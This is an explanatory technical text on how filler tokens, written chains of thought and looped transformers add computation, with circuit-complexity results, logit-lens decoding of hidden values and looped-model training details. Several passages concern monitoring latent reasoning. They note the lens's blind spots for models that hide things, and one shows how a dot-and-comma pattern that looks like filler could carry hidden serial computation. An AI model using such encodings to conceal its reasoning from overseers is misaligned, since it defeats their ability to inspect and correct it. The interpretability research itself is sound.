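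Small models can also benefit from filler. In *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025) added spaces, full stops and other common characters to the prompts of models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters that had not been trained to use filler. The smallest gained up to 12.4 points on multiple-choice questions, and the larger ones gained less. Filler worked best just before the word "Answer:". When filler came after it, the models tended to predict more filler. With more than about a thousand filler tokens, accuracy usually fell to between 20% and 30%, roughly what guessing among four options would give.

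Jang and colleagues think the extra positions make up for a small model's limited capacity. Their attention maps show that filler tokens sometimes attend to the question or the answer options, which fits that explanation but is weaker evidence than a transplant. A gain from filler in a new model could therefore have any of these causes, and finding out which requires examining the model's internals.

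### How this differs from written reasoning

The five values in the equations task have a fixed order, so the researchers could use the task to compare filler with a written chain of thought. They applied the logit lens to DeepSeek V3 on 500 questions in each of three conditions: no filler, 25 dots, and reasoning written in a consistent format.

Without filler, the model does the whole calculation at the answer position in a single pass. Early values in the chain appear in lower layers, and the answer appears near the top. With filler dots, the values appear in the same layer order but are spread over many positions. With written reasoning, each value appears just before the position where the model writes it.

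The hidden calculation over dots looks like one ordinary forward pass with more room, even though the equations form a chain and one might expect only a longer chain of steps to help. The comparison is visual and covers one task and one model, and the researchers don't claim it proves that the two methods use different algorithms.

### Recovering the hidden values without knowing them

The heatmaps described so far require knowing the right values in advance. The researchers also built a procedure for analyzing the model's hidden states without knowing those values.

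1. Save the hidden state at every layer and every filler position.
2. Apply the logit lens to the upper half of the layers, and subtract each token's average probability across all the questions. This removes tokens that score highly regardless of the question, such as formatting words.
3. Add up what is left for each token over all the layers and positions, and keep the 50 highest-scoring tokens.
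4. Give that list to another language model, without the question or the answer, and ask what the first model was thinking about.

In one list, the top entries include the Chinese character for boron, "Neptune", "93" and "5". Boron has atomic number 5 and neptunium has 93, so the question was probably about those two elements.

The researchers measured how often the hidden value was among the top two numbers or words in the list, and how often it was among the top two guesses of the judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. For two-fact addition, both numbers had to be in the top two. These rates cover only questions that the model answered correctly.

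| Task | Model | Top two in the list | Top two guesses of the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-fact addition | DeepSeek V3 | 85% | 94% |
| Two-fact addition | DeepSeek V3 | 35% | 82% |
| Two-fact addition | Kimi K2 | 74% | 90% |
| Letter position | DeepSeek V3 | 67% | 93% |
| Letter position | Kimi K2 | 62% | 90% |
| Systems of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 82% | 83% |

The judge helps most on two-fact addition, where the list often ranks the sum or a neighbouring number above one of the two atomic numbers. It barely helps on the equations, whose random numbers and invented names give it no context.

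A capable judge might work out the answer from general knowledge, so the researchers ran controls on two-fact addition. When they gave the judge the list from a different question, it almost never recovered the right pair. When they removed everything except numbers from DeepSeek's lists, the judge's success rate fell from 82% to 36%, about the same as using the list alone. When they kept the words but replaced the two correct numbers with random ones, its success rate fell to 39%.

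The researchers conclude that the judge chooses among values already in the list. That seems right for most cases, but the 39% is evidence that the judge sometimes supplies a number itself, for instance by converting "boron" to its atomic number, 5. The rates without a judge are the safer measure of what the hidden states contain.

The hidden values in all of these tasks are numbers, cities or elements, which have short names. The researchers limit their claims to such cases, and to models that aren't trying to hide anything. A goal or a plan might not correspond to any one token, and the lens can't detect computation in the attention patterns or in parts of the hidden state that don't affect the scores for words. Most of the internal measurements used compressed copies of the models, although repeating the two-fact analysis on DeepSeek V3 at its original precision gave nearly the same results.

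## Why filler tokens add parallel work and loops add serial steps

Filler tokens give a model more room for parallel work but no additional serial steps, even though they roughly doubled DeepSeek V3's accuracy on the systems of equations, where each value depends on the one before. The theory of circuits makes this limit precise and also gives the exact gain from repeating a network's layers.

### Eight shuffles of five cups

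Put five cups in a row and label them A to E. A shuffle is a string of five digits that gives, for each place in the new row, the place its cup comes from. The shuffle 21345 swaps the first two cups. The shuffle 23451 moves every cup one place to the left, and the first cup goes to the end. The task is to apply these eight shuffles in order and give the final row:

23451, 21345, 13245, 51234, 21345, 12354, 34512, 12435

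A model that writes out its working can record the row after each shuffle:

ABCDE → BCDEA → CBDEA → CDBEA → ACDBE → CADBE → CADEB → DEBCA → DECBA

This takes eight steps, and each needs the row from the step before.

Several workers can do it in fewer rounds, because any two shuffles in a row have the same effect as a single shuffle. For example, 23451 followed by 21345 is the same as 32451, and a worker can calculate this without knowing what order the cups were in. So four workers can combine the eight shuffles in pairs at the same time, two can combine the four results, and one can combine the last two.

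| Round | Shuffles left |
|---|---|
| Start | 23451, 21345, 13245, 51234, 21345, 12354, 34512, 12435 |
| 1 | 32451, 51324, 21354, 34152 |
| 2 | 13425, 35241 |
| 3 | 45321 |

Applying 45321 to ABCDE gives DECBA, as the written chain did. The workers combined shuffles seven times, but the longest chain of dependent steps had three steps. Each round halves the list, so 1,024 shuffles take ten rounds instead of 1,024 steps. A network that repeats its layers could do one round per repetition, because every round uses the same rule.

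Now suppose the network has a fixed number of layers and can only add dots. It can solve the problem by brute force. Five cups can stand in 120 orders, so there are 120⁷, or about 360 trillion, possible histories of the order after each of the first seven shuffles. Each dot takes one history and checks all seven steps at once, since whether the fifth order follows from the fourth doesn't depend on whether the third is right. Only one history passes every check, and its dot applies the last shuffle to get the answer.

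With enough dots, a shallow network can replace a chain of steps by guessing and checking, but every extra shuffle multiplies the number of dots by 120. Theorists therefore ask what a network can do if the number of dots grows only polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. They believe that a network with a fixed number of layers can't track the cups through a long list of shuffles with only polynomially many dots.

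### Circuits and their depth

In this theory, a circuit is a diagram of gates joined by wires that carry 0s and 1s. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one is, and a NOT gate flips its single input. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. Every gate except NOT can have any number of inputs.

The size of a circuit is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. For example, suppose a circuit has inputs x₁, x₂ and x₃ and outputs the majority of three values: x₁, (x₂ OR x₃), and (NOT x₃). If the inputs are 1, 0 and 0, the OR gate outputs 0 and the NOT gate outputs 1, so two of the three values are 1 and the circuit outputs 1. This circuit has three gates and a depth of two, because the OR and NOT gates can work at the same time but the majority gate has to wait for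 them.

A circuit handles inputs of only one length, so theorists study families of circuits, one for each length n, and ask how size and depth grow with n. They also require that a simple procedure can generate every circuit in the family, so that nobody can build answers into the wiring. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) explains that circuits suit transformers better than older models of computation that read one symbol at a time, because a transformer is also a fixed stack of stages, with everything in each stage happening in parallel.

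The classes below allow a polynomial number of gates and differ mainly in depth. The logarithm of n, written log n, is the number of times you can halve n before reaching 1. It grows very slowly, from about 10 when n is a thousand to about 20 when n is a million.

| Class | Depth for inputs of length n | A problem in the class |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 (no majority gates) | fixed | whether every 1 in a string has a 0 after it |
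| TC0 | fixed | whether a string has an odd number of 1s |
| TC1 | in proportion to log n | composing a list of shuffles |
| TCd | in proportion to (log n)^d | finding the output of a circuit of that depth |
| NC | any fixed power of log n | everything in the rows above |
| P | any polynomial | working out what follows from a list of if-then rules |

P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. NC contains the problems in P that can be solved quickly if enough processors share the work.

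TC0 circuits have fixed depth, but they can still compute whether a string has an odd number of 1s. One layer of gates can run all the tests that London and Kanade used as training labels, and a few more gates can combine the results. TC0 also includes multiplying two long numbers, which is consistent with the gains some large models get from filler tokens on four-digit multiplication.

Nobody has proved that the larger classes in the table contain more than TC0. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that it is still open whether TC0 equals P. Most theorists think TC0 is much smaller than P, and claims that a problem can't be solved with filler tokens rest on this belief.

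### What blank tokens can compute

A transformer with a fixed number of layers is known to stay inside TC0. Each attention layer takes weighted averages, which circuits with majority gates can compute in a fixed number of levels, so a fixed number of layers becomes a circuit of fixed depth. Pfau and colleagues pointed out that filler dots don't change this. Adding n³ dots to an input of n tokens makes the circuit wider, but its depth stays the same and its size is still polynomial in n.

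Earlier work left open whether filler tokens let a transformer solve every problem in TC0. In *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and polynomially many filler tokens solves exactly the problems in TC0.

Their proof uses logic. One can describe a property of a string by a formula with variables that stand for positions, for example:

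for every position i, if there is a 1 at i, then there is a position j after i with a 0.

To evaluate a formula with k variables on a string of length n, the network uses n^k blank tokens, one for each way of assigning positions to the variables. For the string 0110 and the variables i and j, that makes 16 tokens.

1. Each token works out its own assignment from its place in the row, by dividing and taking remainders. The seventh token gets i = 2 and j = 3.
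2. It uses attention to look up the characters at those positions, and checks whether j comes after i and has a 0. The seventh token finds a 1 at position 3, so its result is false. The eighth, with i = 2 and j = 4, finds a 0, so its result is true.
3. To settle "there is a position j", each token attends to the four tokens that share its value of i and averages their results, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For i = 2, one of the four is true, so the average is 0.25. Anything above 1/(2n), here 0.125, means that at least one was true.
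4. Each token then checks that its i either doesn't hold a 1 or passed the previous step.
5. To settle "for every position i", each token averages over the four tokens that share its value of j. Only an average above (2n − 1)/(2n), here 0.875, means that all were true. For 0110 the average is 1, so the string has the property.

A string of 1,000 characters needs a million blank tokens, but the number of layers doesn't grow with the string, because it depends only on the formula. The proof also covers formulas containing "for more than half of all pairs i and j", which the network evaluates by comparing an average with one half. Logicians showed in 1990 that these extended formulas describe exactly the problems in TC0, which completes the proof.

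The 3SUM task has the same form, since the task is to decide whether there are positions i, j and k whose items add up to zero. The recipe in the proof would use n³ tokens, one for each triple, but Pfau's network needed only one dot for each pair.

### What loops add

A looped transformer has some initial layers, a block that it runs several times, and some final layers. Merrill and Sabharwal let the number of repetitions grow with the input length n. They proved that, for any d ≥ 1, transformers with polynomially many blank tokens and on the order of (log n)^d repetitions solve exactly the problems in TC^d. If the number of repetitions can grow as any fixed power of log n, these transformers can solve every problem in NC.

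The proof uses a looped transformer that runs any circuit described in its input. Every gate starts with the value "undefined". On each repetition, a block of two layers fetches the values of each gate's inputs. If they are all defined, the gate takes its proper value, and otherwise it stays undefined. In the three-gate example, once the network has read the inputs, one repetition computes the OR and NOT gates and the next computes the majority gate. The number of repetitions needed is therefore the depth of the circuit, regardless of its size.

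Most problems don't include a description of a circuit that solves them, so the network has to produce one first. It divides the blank tokens into blocks, and each block computes one symbol of the description in parallel with the others. The loops then run the circuit.

A network can also get depth from separate layers instead of a repeated block. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) points out that a network with the same number of separate layers solves the same problems as a looped one, provided a simple procedure can generate its parameters. The loop needs far fewer parameters, and its number of repetitions can change with the problem.

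### What written chains add

A transformer can compute more when it writes out a chain of thought. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) showed in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* how the gain depends on the number of tokens the model writes before it answers. Each token can record the computation's progress.

A chain only about log n tokens long adds almost no computational power. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey, transformers with such short chains and numbers of modest precision are still inside TC0. The same guess-and-check method works here as for the cups. Ten tokens chosen from two symbols can form only 1,024 different texts, and for chains of length log n the number of possible texts is polynomial in n, so a wide, shallow network can try them all at once.

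With a chain about as long as the input, a transformer can simulate any finite automaton, a machine that reads symbols one at a time and remembers which of a fixed number of states it is in. Tracking the cups takes an automaton with 120 states, one for each order of the cups. Without written tokens, no transformer of fixed depth can simulate every automaton unless TC0 equals NC1, a class that contains it, which most theorists doubt. With about n² tokens, a transformer can tell whether a path connects two points in a network of one-way links. With polynomially many tokens, it can solve exactly the problems in P.

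Written chains are therefore the most powerful of the three methods, if the usual beliefs about these classes are right, but a model has to write a chain's tokens one after another. The cup problem doesn't require that extra power, and a loop can solve it in far fewer serial steps.

### Numerical precision and other assumptions

All of these results depend on how precisely the network stores its numbers. When it averages over a million positions, it has to distinguish 500,000 ones from 500,001, which it can't do if its numbers have only a few bits. Svete and colleagues proved that if the number of bits stays fixed as inputs grow, a transformer with polynomially many blank tokens reaches only AC0, and with loops only ACd, which is TCd without the majority gates. If the number of bits grows in proportion to log n, the transformer reaches TC0 without loops and TCd with them.

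Beyond that point, more bits or longer lists of numbers at each position don't enlarge the class of problems the network can solve, but more loops do. Svete and colleagues suggest that a designer with a limited number of serial steps should use only about log n of them for precision and the rest for looping.

Merrill and Sabharwal's 2025 proofs also use a simplified form of attention, in which each position gives all its weight to the highest-scoring keys and divides it equally among ties. In real models, every key gets some weight. Sharpening the weights can imitate the simplified form for inputs of a given length, but this breaks down as inputs get longer. Svete and colleagues showed that ordinary attention reaches the same classes if the sharpness and other settings may change with input length. Their proofs assume a particular way of rounding numbers, and they warn that the results may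 not carry over to the floating-point arithmetic real models use.

The number of blank tokens required is less realistic. A formula with three variables and a 1,000-token prompt would need a billion blank tokens, whereas the experiments on large models used at most a few thousand, and the benefit often faded with fewer than that.

The theorems also cover only which problems some setting of the parameters could solve, and training may not find that setting. Svete and colleagues make no claim about learning. Pfau's small networks had enough layers and dots for 3SUM but failed to learn the method from dots alone.

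### 300 dots in a 60-layer model

DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 both have 60 layers. Adding 300 dots to a prompt gives either model 18,000 more hidden states. But each step that depends on an earlier one has to happen in a higher layer, so the longest chain of dependent steps is still 60 layers long.

| Addition to a 60-layer model | Longest possible chain, in layer-steps |
|---|---|
| nothing | 60 |
| 300 dots | 60 |
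| running all the layers five times | 300 |
| 300 written tokens | about 18,000 |

The second row also holds when the model writes the dots itself, as Kimi K2.5 did in one test. Each dot then takes a separate forward pass, so the computer does run 300 more steps in sequence. But each pass sends only another dot back to the first layer, and that dot was already certain before the pass began.

Sixty layers is enough for many problems. A network that combined the cup shuffles in pairs, one round per layer, could process a million of them in 20 layers, so in principle a 60-layer network has enough depth for any list of shuffles that fits in a prompt. If such a model fails on eight shuffles, training probably didn't teach it to combine them in pairs, or it can't do so reliably. The theorem about fixed depth doesn't explain that failure. But for a repeated cipher with no known shortcut, 60 layers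 could be a real limit.

### Why dots can help with a chain of equations

One question in the equations task required the model to work out 50, 100, 79, 158 and 129 in turn. These four sequential operations fit easily in 60 layers. DeepSeek V3 got some of the task's questions right without filler, so it had enough depth for those.

The chain is also less serial than it looks. The answer is 2 × (2 × 50 − 21) − 29, which equals 4 × 50 − 2 × 21 − 29. The products don't depend on one another, so a network could compute them in parallel and then add them up. This works for longer chains too, because fixed-depth circuits with majority gates can multiply and add long lists of numbers, a result from 2002 that Svete and colleagues cite. Finding the relevant equations is harder to do in parallel, because the network has to follow each variable to the one that defines it, but this task has only two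 such links.

DeepSeek V3 doesn't seem to use this shortcut, which would produce 200 and 42 as intermediate values. *Reading Between the Dots* used the logit lens and found the original intermediate values, such as 100, 79 and 158, with and without dots.

Swapping stored states between questions showed that the dots take part in the calculation, but not why more positions make a short chain more reliable. The dots may divide up the preparation. While one dot computes 2 × 50, others could look up the equation for the next variable and the numbers in the question, so that the next operation is ready when each result arrives. Without filler, one hidden state at the answer position has to hold all of this. Alternatively, several dots may do the same calculation, and the answer position averages out some of their errors. Both conjectures are consistent with the lens readings and the swaps, and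 neither requires a chain longer than 60 layer-steps.

*Think Fast* (2026) added between 10 and 1,000 counting tokens to the questions in a range of benchmarks. Averaged over the benchmarks, this filler had practically no effect at any length, while repeating the question gave moderate gains for GPT-5.4 and the Claude Opus models. The filler result suggests that models don't generally lack room for extra computation. On Sally-Anne problems, which ask what a character with a false belief will do, 50 or more counting tokens raised GPT-5.4's score and lowered the Opus models' scores.

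Baherwani and colleagues found that a Qwen model solved about 90% of four-digit multiplications but almost no multi-step arithmetic problems with any type of filler. We would expect this if the arithmetic needed more dependent steps than the model could fit into one forward pass. But a model can fail at arithmetic for other reasons, so the result is weak evidence that depth was the limit.

### Tokens that the model chooses

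The theorem about blank tokens applies to filler that someone could write down without running the model, such as dots, counting, the alphabet or a copy of the question. It does not apply to a token that depends on what the network has just computed, even if that token means nothing to a reader.

Suppose a model had a nonsense syllable for each of the 120 orders of the cups and wrote the matching one after each shuffle. The next pass could read the exact order from that syllable, so this chain of thought would allow as much serial computation as one in English. The abstract tokens in *Thinking Without Words* can carry results forward in this way.

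The model could record the order of the cups using only two symbols, a dot and a comma. Seven of these marks can form 128 different patterns, enough to give each of the 120 possible orders its own. A row of 56 marks could then record the order after each of the eight shuffles. To a reader, the row would look much like ordinary filler, except that its pattern would change with the problem.

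## Transformers that repeat their own layers

In the Rubik's cube example, the model finds "Hungary" at layer 50, too late to use the facts about capitals in layer 20. A looped transformer can run layer 20 again instead of writing the word. It passes the hidden states from the top of a block of layers back to the bottom, and writes only after the last round.

### The loop as an algorithm

To produce one token, a looped transformer goes through four steps.

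1. It turns the row of tokens into hidden states. Some designs then run a few ordinary layers once.
2. It runs the repeated block, which updates the hidden states at every position.
3. If the stopping rule isn't met, it runs the same block again on the updated states.
4. Otherwise it runs any remaining layers and scores the vocabulary for the next token.

The states passed between rounds hold far more information than a written token. All rounds use the same parameters, so a model can run more rounds without getting larger.

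Looped transformers differ in which layers they repeat. The two Ouro models in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) repeat the whole stack. Huginn, the model in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025), runs two layers once, repeats the next four, and finishes with two more. *Learning from Recurrence* (2026) starts from an ordinary trained model, repeats its middle four layers, and continues training it with a varying number of loops.

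The number of layers a hidden state passes through is the effective depth, for which *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) gives the formula

effective depth = fixed layers + loops × repeated layers

| Model | Fixed layers | Repeated layers | Loops | Effective depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 4 | 4 | 32 | 132 |
| Ouro 1.4B | 0 | 24 | 4 | 96 |
| Ouro 2.6B | 0 | 48 | 4 | 192 |
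| Converted model in *Learning from Recurrence* | 12 | 4 | 32 | 140 |

Some designs also give the block the question again in every round. An old method for finding square roots shows why this helps. To find the square root of 9, the method starts with any positive guess x and repeatedly replaces it with the average of x and 9/x. Starting from 1, the guesses are 5, 3.4, 3.02 and 3.0001. Starting from 20, it takes one more round to reach about the same answer. The method needs the number 9 in every round, because without it different starting guesses would not lead to the same answer.

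Huginn works in a similar way. Its first two layers turn the text into a set of states E, its loop starts from random numbers H₀, and each round computes

Hᵣ = B(E, Hᵣ₋₁)

where B is the repeated block. Geiping and colleagues started the loop from several different random states and found that it followed similar paths each time. The square-root method also suggests a stopping rule, which is to stop when another round barely changes the result. Huginn can use this rule without any training for it, by comparing the next-token probabilities after successive loops.

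### Learning when to stop

The idea of repeating a transformer's layers is almost as old as the transformer. *Universal Transformers* (Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues, 2018) replaced the stack of layers with a single block that updates every position in parallel, in repeated rounds. At the start of each round, the network adds an encoding of the position and the round number to each hidden state.

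They also let each position stop at its own time, using a method Alex Graves invented for recurrent networks. Each position produces a halting probability in every round. Once its probabilities add up to more than a threshold, its state stays fixed, but the other positions can still read it as they continue.

On a set of 20 question-answering tasks about short stories, the Universal Transformer with halting got 0.21% of answers wrong, compared with 15.2% for a standard transformer. The Universal Transformer used more rounds on harder questions, averaging 2.3 when the answer depended on one fact in the story, 3.1 for two facts and 3.8 for three.

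However, the loop didn't give the network a general procedure. After training on strings of 40 digits, the looped network copied 35% of 400-digit strings perfectly, compared with 3% for the standard transformer. But it got only 2% of 400-digit additions entirely right.

Learned halting proved fragile. *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026) reports that later versions of the Universal Transformer often dropped it. One problem is that the training signal that discourages extra computation reaches only the last round, which biases what the network learns about when to stop. In *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026), a Universal Transformer with halting had to decide whether a path connects two points in a network of links. On problems that needed more steps than those in training, it barely increased its number of rounds, and at eight or more links it did no better than chance. The paper's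 own model lets the user set the number of rounds.

### A looped transformer that runs programs

A looped transformer with suitable parameters can do anything an ordinary computer can do, within the limits of its memory. Giannou, Rajput and colleagues showed this in *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (2023) by setting the parameters by hand.

In "Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers", the input row holds a scratchpad, a memory and a list of instructions. The scratchpad includes a program counter, the address of the next instruction. The network's whole output row becomes its next input row, and each loop carries out one instruction.

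The only instruction is SUBLEQ(a, b, c), which subtracts the number in memory cell a from the number in cell b and stores the result in b. If the result is zero or less, the program jumps to line c. Otherwise it continues to the next line. Computer scientists have known since the 1980s that one such instruction is enough to write any program.

Suppose the memory holds A = 3, B = 7, Z = 0 and M = −1, and the program has three lines:

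- Line 1: SUBLEQ(A, B, 3)
- Line 2: SUBLEQ(Z, M, 1)
- Line 3: SUBLEQ(Z, M, 3)

| Loop | Line | Subtraction | Next line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | B = 7 − 3 = 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | M = −1 − 0 = −1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | B = 4 − 3 = 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | M = −1 − 0 = −1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | B = 1 − 3 = −2 | 3 |
| 6 | 3 | M = −1 − 0 = −1 | 3 |

The program keeps subtracting 3 from 7 until the result is no longer positive. B would have ended at exactly 0 if 7 were a multiple of 3, so the program tests divisibility. Line 2 subtracts 0 from −1, which always triggers the jump. Line 3 jumps to itself forever in the same way. Giannou and colleagues end a program this way because further loops then change nothing.

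Within a loop, the network does the following in nine layers:

1. Attention copies the instruction at the counter's address into the scratchpad.
2. Attention copies the two numbers that the instruction refers to.
3. The feed-forward networks subtract one from the other in binary, by flipping the bits of the first number, adding one, and adding the second number.
4. Attention writes the result back to memory.
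5. The feed-forward networks check whether the result is zero or less and set the counter to the next address.
6. A last layer rounds off the small errors that attention introduces.

Attention can find an address because every column carries its position in binary, written with +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0. In a row of eight columns, column 5 has the code (+1, −1, +1). Multiplying the counter's code by a column's code, entry by entry, and summing gives 3 if they match and at most 1 if they don't. Attention then gives the matching column far more weight than the others.

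The network has nine layers regardless of the program's length. A longer program needs more loops and slightly larger hidden states to hold longer addresses. With a more flexible instruction that can call ready-made functions, thirteen layers are enough to invert matrices or to train a small neural network described in the input.

This construction is a serial virtual machine on parallel hardware, in the sense used for the Game Boy and the brain. Its state is a counter and a memory, each instruction depends on the one before, and none of it is in words. The construction shows that a looped transformer can implement such a machine, but not that training would produce one. Giannou and colleagues note that their construction has nothing in common with how real language models are trained.

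### Training language models to loop

Large looped models are difficult to train, partly because the same parameters act on their own output many times. Geiping and colleagues failed twice to train Huginn before a third attempt worked. In one failed attempt, repeated mixing made the hidden states at all positions nearly identical, so the model predicted much the same thing at every position. In the other, the looped block learned early on to ignore the state from the previous loop, so 32 loops gave the same predictions as one. They solved both problems by changing how the network rescales its states and lowering the learning rate.

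The final model has 3.5 billion parameters and was trained on about 800 billion tokens. The number of loops varied randomly during training, averaging 32, so that the model would work at many depths. To save memory, only the last eight loops of each run were used to adjust the block.

Zhu and colleagues trained Ouro on 7.7 trillion tokens. They began with eight loops, but the training error jumped about, so they reduced the number to four. Ouro has an exit gate that learns when to stop. After each loop t, the gate gives a probability λₜ of stopping there, and the probability of having stopped by loop n is

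1 − (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂) … (1 − λₙ)

If the gate gives stopping probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8 after the first three loops, the cumulative stopping probability is 0.1, then 0.55, then 0.91. With a threshold of 0.5, the model answers after two loops, and with a threshold of 0.9, it answers after three.

For each token, the training minimises

p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + p₃L₃ + p₄L₄ − βH(p)

where pₜ is the probability of stopping exactly after loop t and Lₜ is the prediction error at that loop. H(p) is the entropy of these probabilities, which is larger when they are more evenly spread, and β sets how much this counts. Without the entropy term, later loops would get more of the training because their errors are slightly lower. They would then improve further and attract still more of it, until the gate always ran all four loops.

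In a second stage, the researchers froze the language model and trained just the gate to continue only where another loop would clearly reduce the error. With an average of 2.5 loops, the 1.4-billion-parameter model scored about 66% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, compared with 67% when it always ran four loops.

### What more loops gain

With 32 loops, Huginn scored 34.8% on GSM8K, and with one loop it scored 0%. This contrast exaggerates the benefit of looping, because stopping a looped model after one loop leaves its computation unfinished. Geiping and colleagues therefore also trained the same network to use its block only once. After 180 billion training tokens, this version scored 1.8% and Huginn scored 9.0%. The GSM8K prompts included worked solutions, so the loops supplemented written reasoning rather than replacing it.

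The gain from extra loops levels off at different points on different tasks. On HellaSwag, where the model picks a sensible ending for a passage, eight loops were nearly as good as more. On a set of hard science questions, accuracy levelled off after 8 to 12 loops when the prompt contained only the question, about 20 when it included one solved example, and about 32 when it included 25 to 50. Longer prompts seem to benefit from more loops because they give the model more information to process.

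Harder subjects don't always take more loops. When Huginn stopped looping on each token once its predictions had settled, it used an average of 3.5 more loops on questions about moral scenarios than on high-school mathematics. This rule is based on when the output stops changing, which can happen long before a problem is solved, or on a wrong answer.

Ouro's scores show how performance changes when a model runs for more loops than it was trained with. The columns give percentage scores on MMLU for the 1.4-billion-parameter base model, and on two sets of competition problems, AIME 2025 and OlympiadBench, for versions fine-tuned to write long solutions.

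| Loops | Ouro 1.4B, MMLU | Ouro 1.4B-Thinking, AIME 2025 | Ouro 2.6B-Thinking, OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.2 | 0.3 | 19.0 |
| 2 | 60.4 | 25.0 | 68.6 |
| 3 | 66.7 | 43.3 | 75.6 |
| 4 | 67.5 | 46.3 | 76.4 |
| 5 | 66.6 | 47.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 | 65.8 | 43.0 | 69.2 |
| 7 | 65.3 | 41.0 | 57.6 |
| 8 | 64.5 | 38.0 | 39.3 |

The scores peak at or near four loops, the number used for most of the training, and most of the gain comes from the second loop. Beyond the peak, MMLU scores fall only slightly, but the larger model's OlympiadBench score drops by almost half. Small errors at each token probably add up over the thousands of predictions in a written solution, whereas a multiple-choice answer takes only one. Unlike the square-root method, Ouro's loop does not get steadily closer to the answer the longer it runs.

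Huginn handles extra loops better, perhaps because the number of loops varied widely during its training. A version of the model with parameters averaged over the last part of training did best on GSM8K with 64 loops, twice the average number used in training. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) studies extra loops in small models by separating the number of steps a problem needs from the number of loops the model runs.

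Ouro matches ordinary models with two to three times as many parameters on many tests. With 1.4 billion parameters, it scored 78.9% on GSM8K, compared with 72.9% for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3. The larger Ouro scored 90.9% on a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 62.3% for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3. Both Ouro models scored lower than these Qwen models on MMLU, which relies more on stored facts. The last stages of Ouro's training included many solved maths problems, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of looping.

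Looping saves parameter storage but not computation. Four loops through 2.6 billion parameters take roughly as much arithmetic as one pass through 10 billion. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out that each loop adds to the waiting time, since loops have to run one after another, and that a standard implementation stores separate keys and values for every loop, which increases memory use.

Much of the 2026 work on looped models looked for more efficient ways to get the same benefit. Besides the conversion of existing models, *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) lists designs that repeat only a middle block, that combine looping with sets of specialised sub-networks, and that link the decision to stop looping to an external memory.

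### A path from late loops to early ones

One solution to the memory problem changes which earlier results a computation can use. Normally, each loop at a new position reads only what the same loop stored at earlier positions. A result from loop 4 at one position therefore can't reach loop 1 at the next, except through the written token.

To save memory, Zhu and colleagues tried keeping only the keys and values from the last loop while the model was writing its answer. Accuracy on GSM8K barely changed, from 78.92% to 78.85%. Keeping only those from loop 1 reduced it to 18.7%. For the prompt, the model still needed the keys and values from all four loops.

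When only the last loop's results are available, loop 1 at a new position reads what loop 4 produced at earlier positions. Information can then pass from late loops to early ones without being turned into a word, and the longest possible chain of dependent steps grows with every token. Nothing suggests that Ouro uses this path for longer calculations, since it wasn't trained with the path and its scores didn't improve.

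Huginn normally starts each token's loop from random numbers, but it can start from the previous token's final state instead, which saves one or two loops on average. This is close to continuous thoughts, which feed hidden states back as inputs. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (2026) distinguishes looping, which adds computation in the depth of the network, from continuous thoughts, which add it along the sequence of tokens.

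### Using a fact more than once

Zhu and colleagues also tested whether looping helps a model store more or use what it stores better. They generated biographies of up to 500,000 imaginary people, with attributes such as birth date, university and employer, and trained small models to memorise them. Models stored about two bits per parameter with or without loops.

Loops did help with combining known rules. In another task, the model reads an expression such as (5 × 7) + 9 and has to give the result modulo 23 without writing any steps. Here the answer is 21, because 35 + 9 = 44 and 44 − 23 = 21. The table shows accuracy on expressions with 10, 16 and 24 operations.

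| Network | 10 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 separate layers | 93.6% | 94.4% | 34.8% |
| 3 layers, run once | 75.4% | 29.8% | 11.0% |
| 3 layers, run 4 times | 97.9% | 95.8% | 92.2% |
| 2 layers, run 6 times | 98.1% | 96.3% | 78.0% |
| 6 layers, run twice | 93.4% | 88.5% | 35.1% |

All the networks except the one that runs three layers once have an effective depth of 12, so depth alone doesn't explain the results. An ordinary network may need the rule for multiplying modulo 23 at several depths and has to learn a separate copy for each, while a looped network can learn the rule once and apply it in every round. The researchers similarly conjecture that sharing layers reduces the number of possible solutions that training has to search through. Looped models also needed fewer examples to learn to answer questions that chain three facts together.

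In theory, a looped transformer can also follow a long chain of facts in fewer loops than the chain has steps. Zhu and colleagues prove that a one-layer looped network can determine whether a path connects two points in a number of loops that grows only with the logarithm of the path's length. In each loop, it joins the paths it has already found end to end, much as the workers combined cup shuffles in pairs. The proof assumes that every position can read later positions, which positions in a language model can't do.

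### Looking for steps inside the loop

A written chain of thought for the equations task contains intermediate values such as 100, 79 and 158 before the answer, 129. If looped models computed the answer in the same way, these values might appear in successive loops.

Ouro's training doesn't specifically encourage it to work this way. Training applies the output layer after every loop and scores each prediction against the same next token, so every loop learns to predict that token as well as it can. Applying the output layer after loop 2, as the logit lens would, therefore shows an early version of the answer and not necessarily an intermediate result.

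Zhu and colleagues studied how these versions change by asking the model whether the two questions in each of 1,000 pairs from Quora meant the same thing. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the model's answers from its hidden states. A probe could predict a loop's answer well from states within that loop, but not from the state at the end of the previous loop. The answers after loops 2 and 3 agreed in 551 cases, and after loops 2 and 4 in only 361. From loop 4 onwards, the answers hardly changed.

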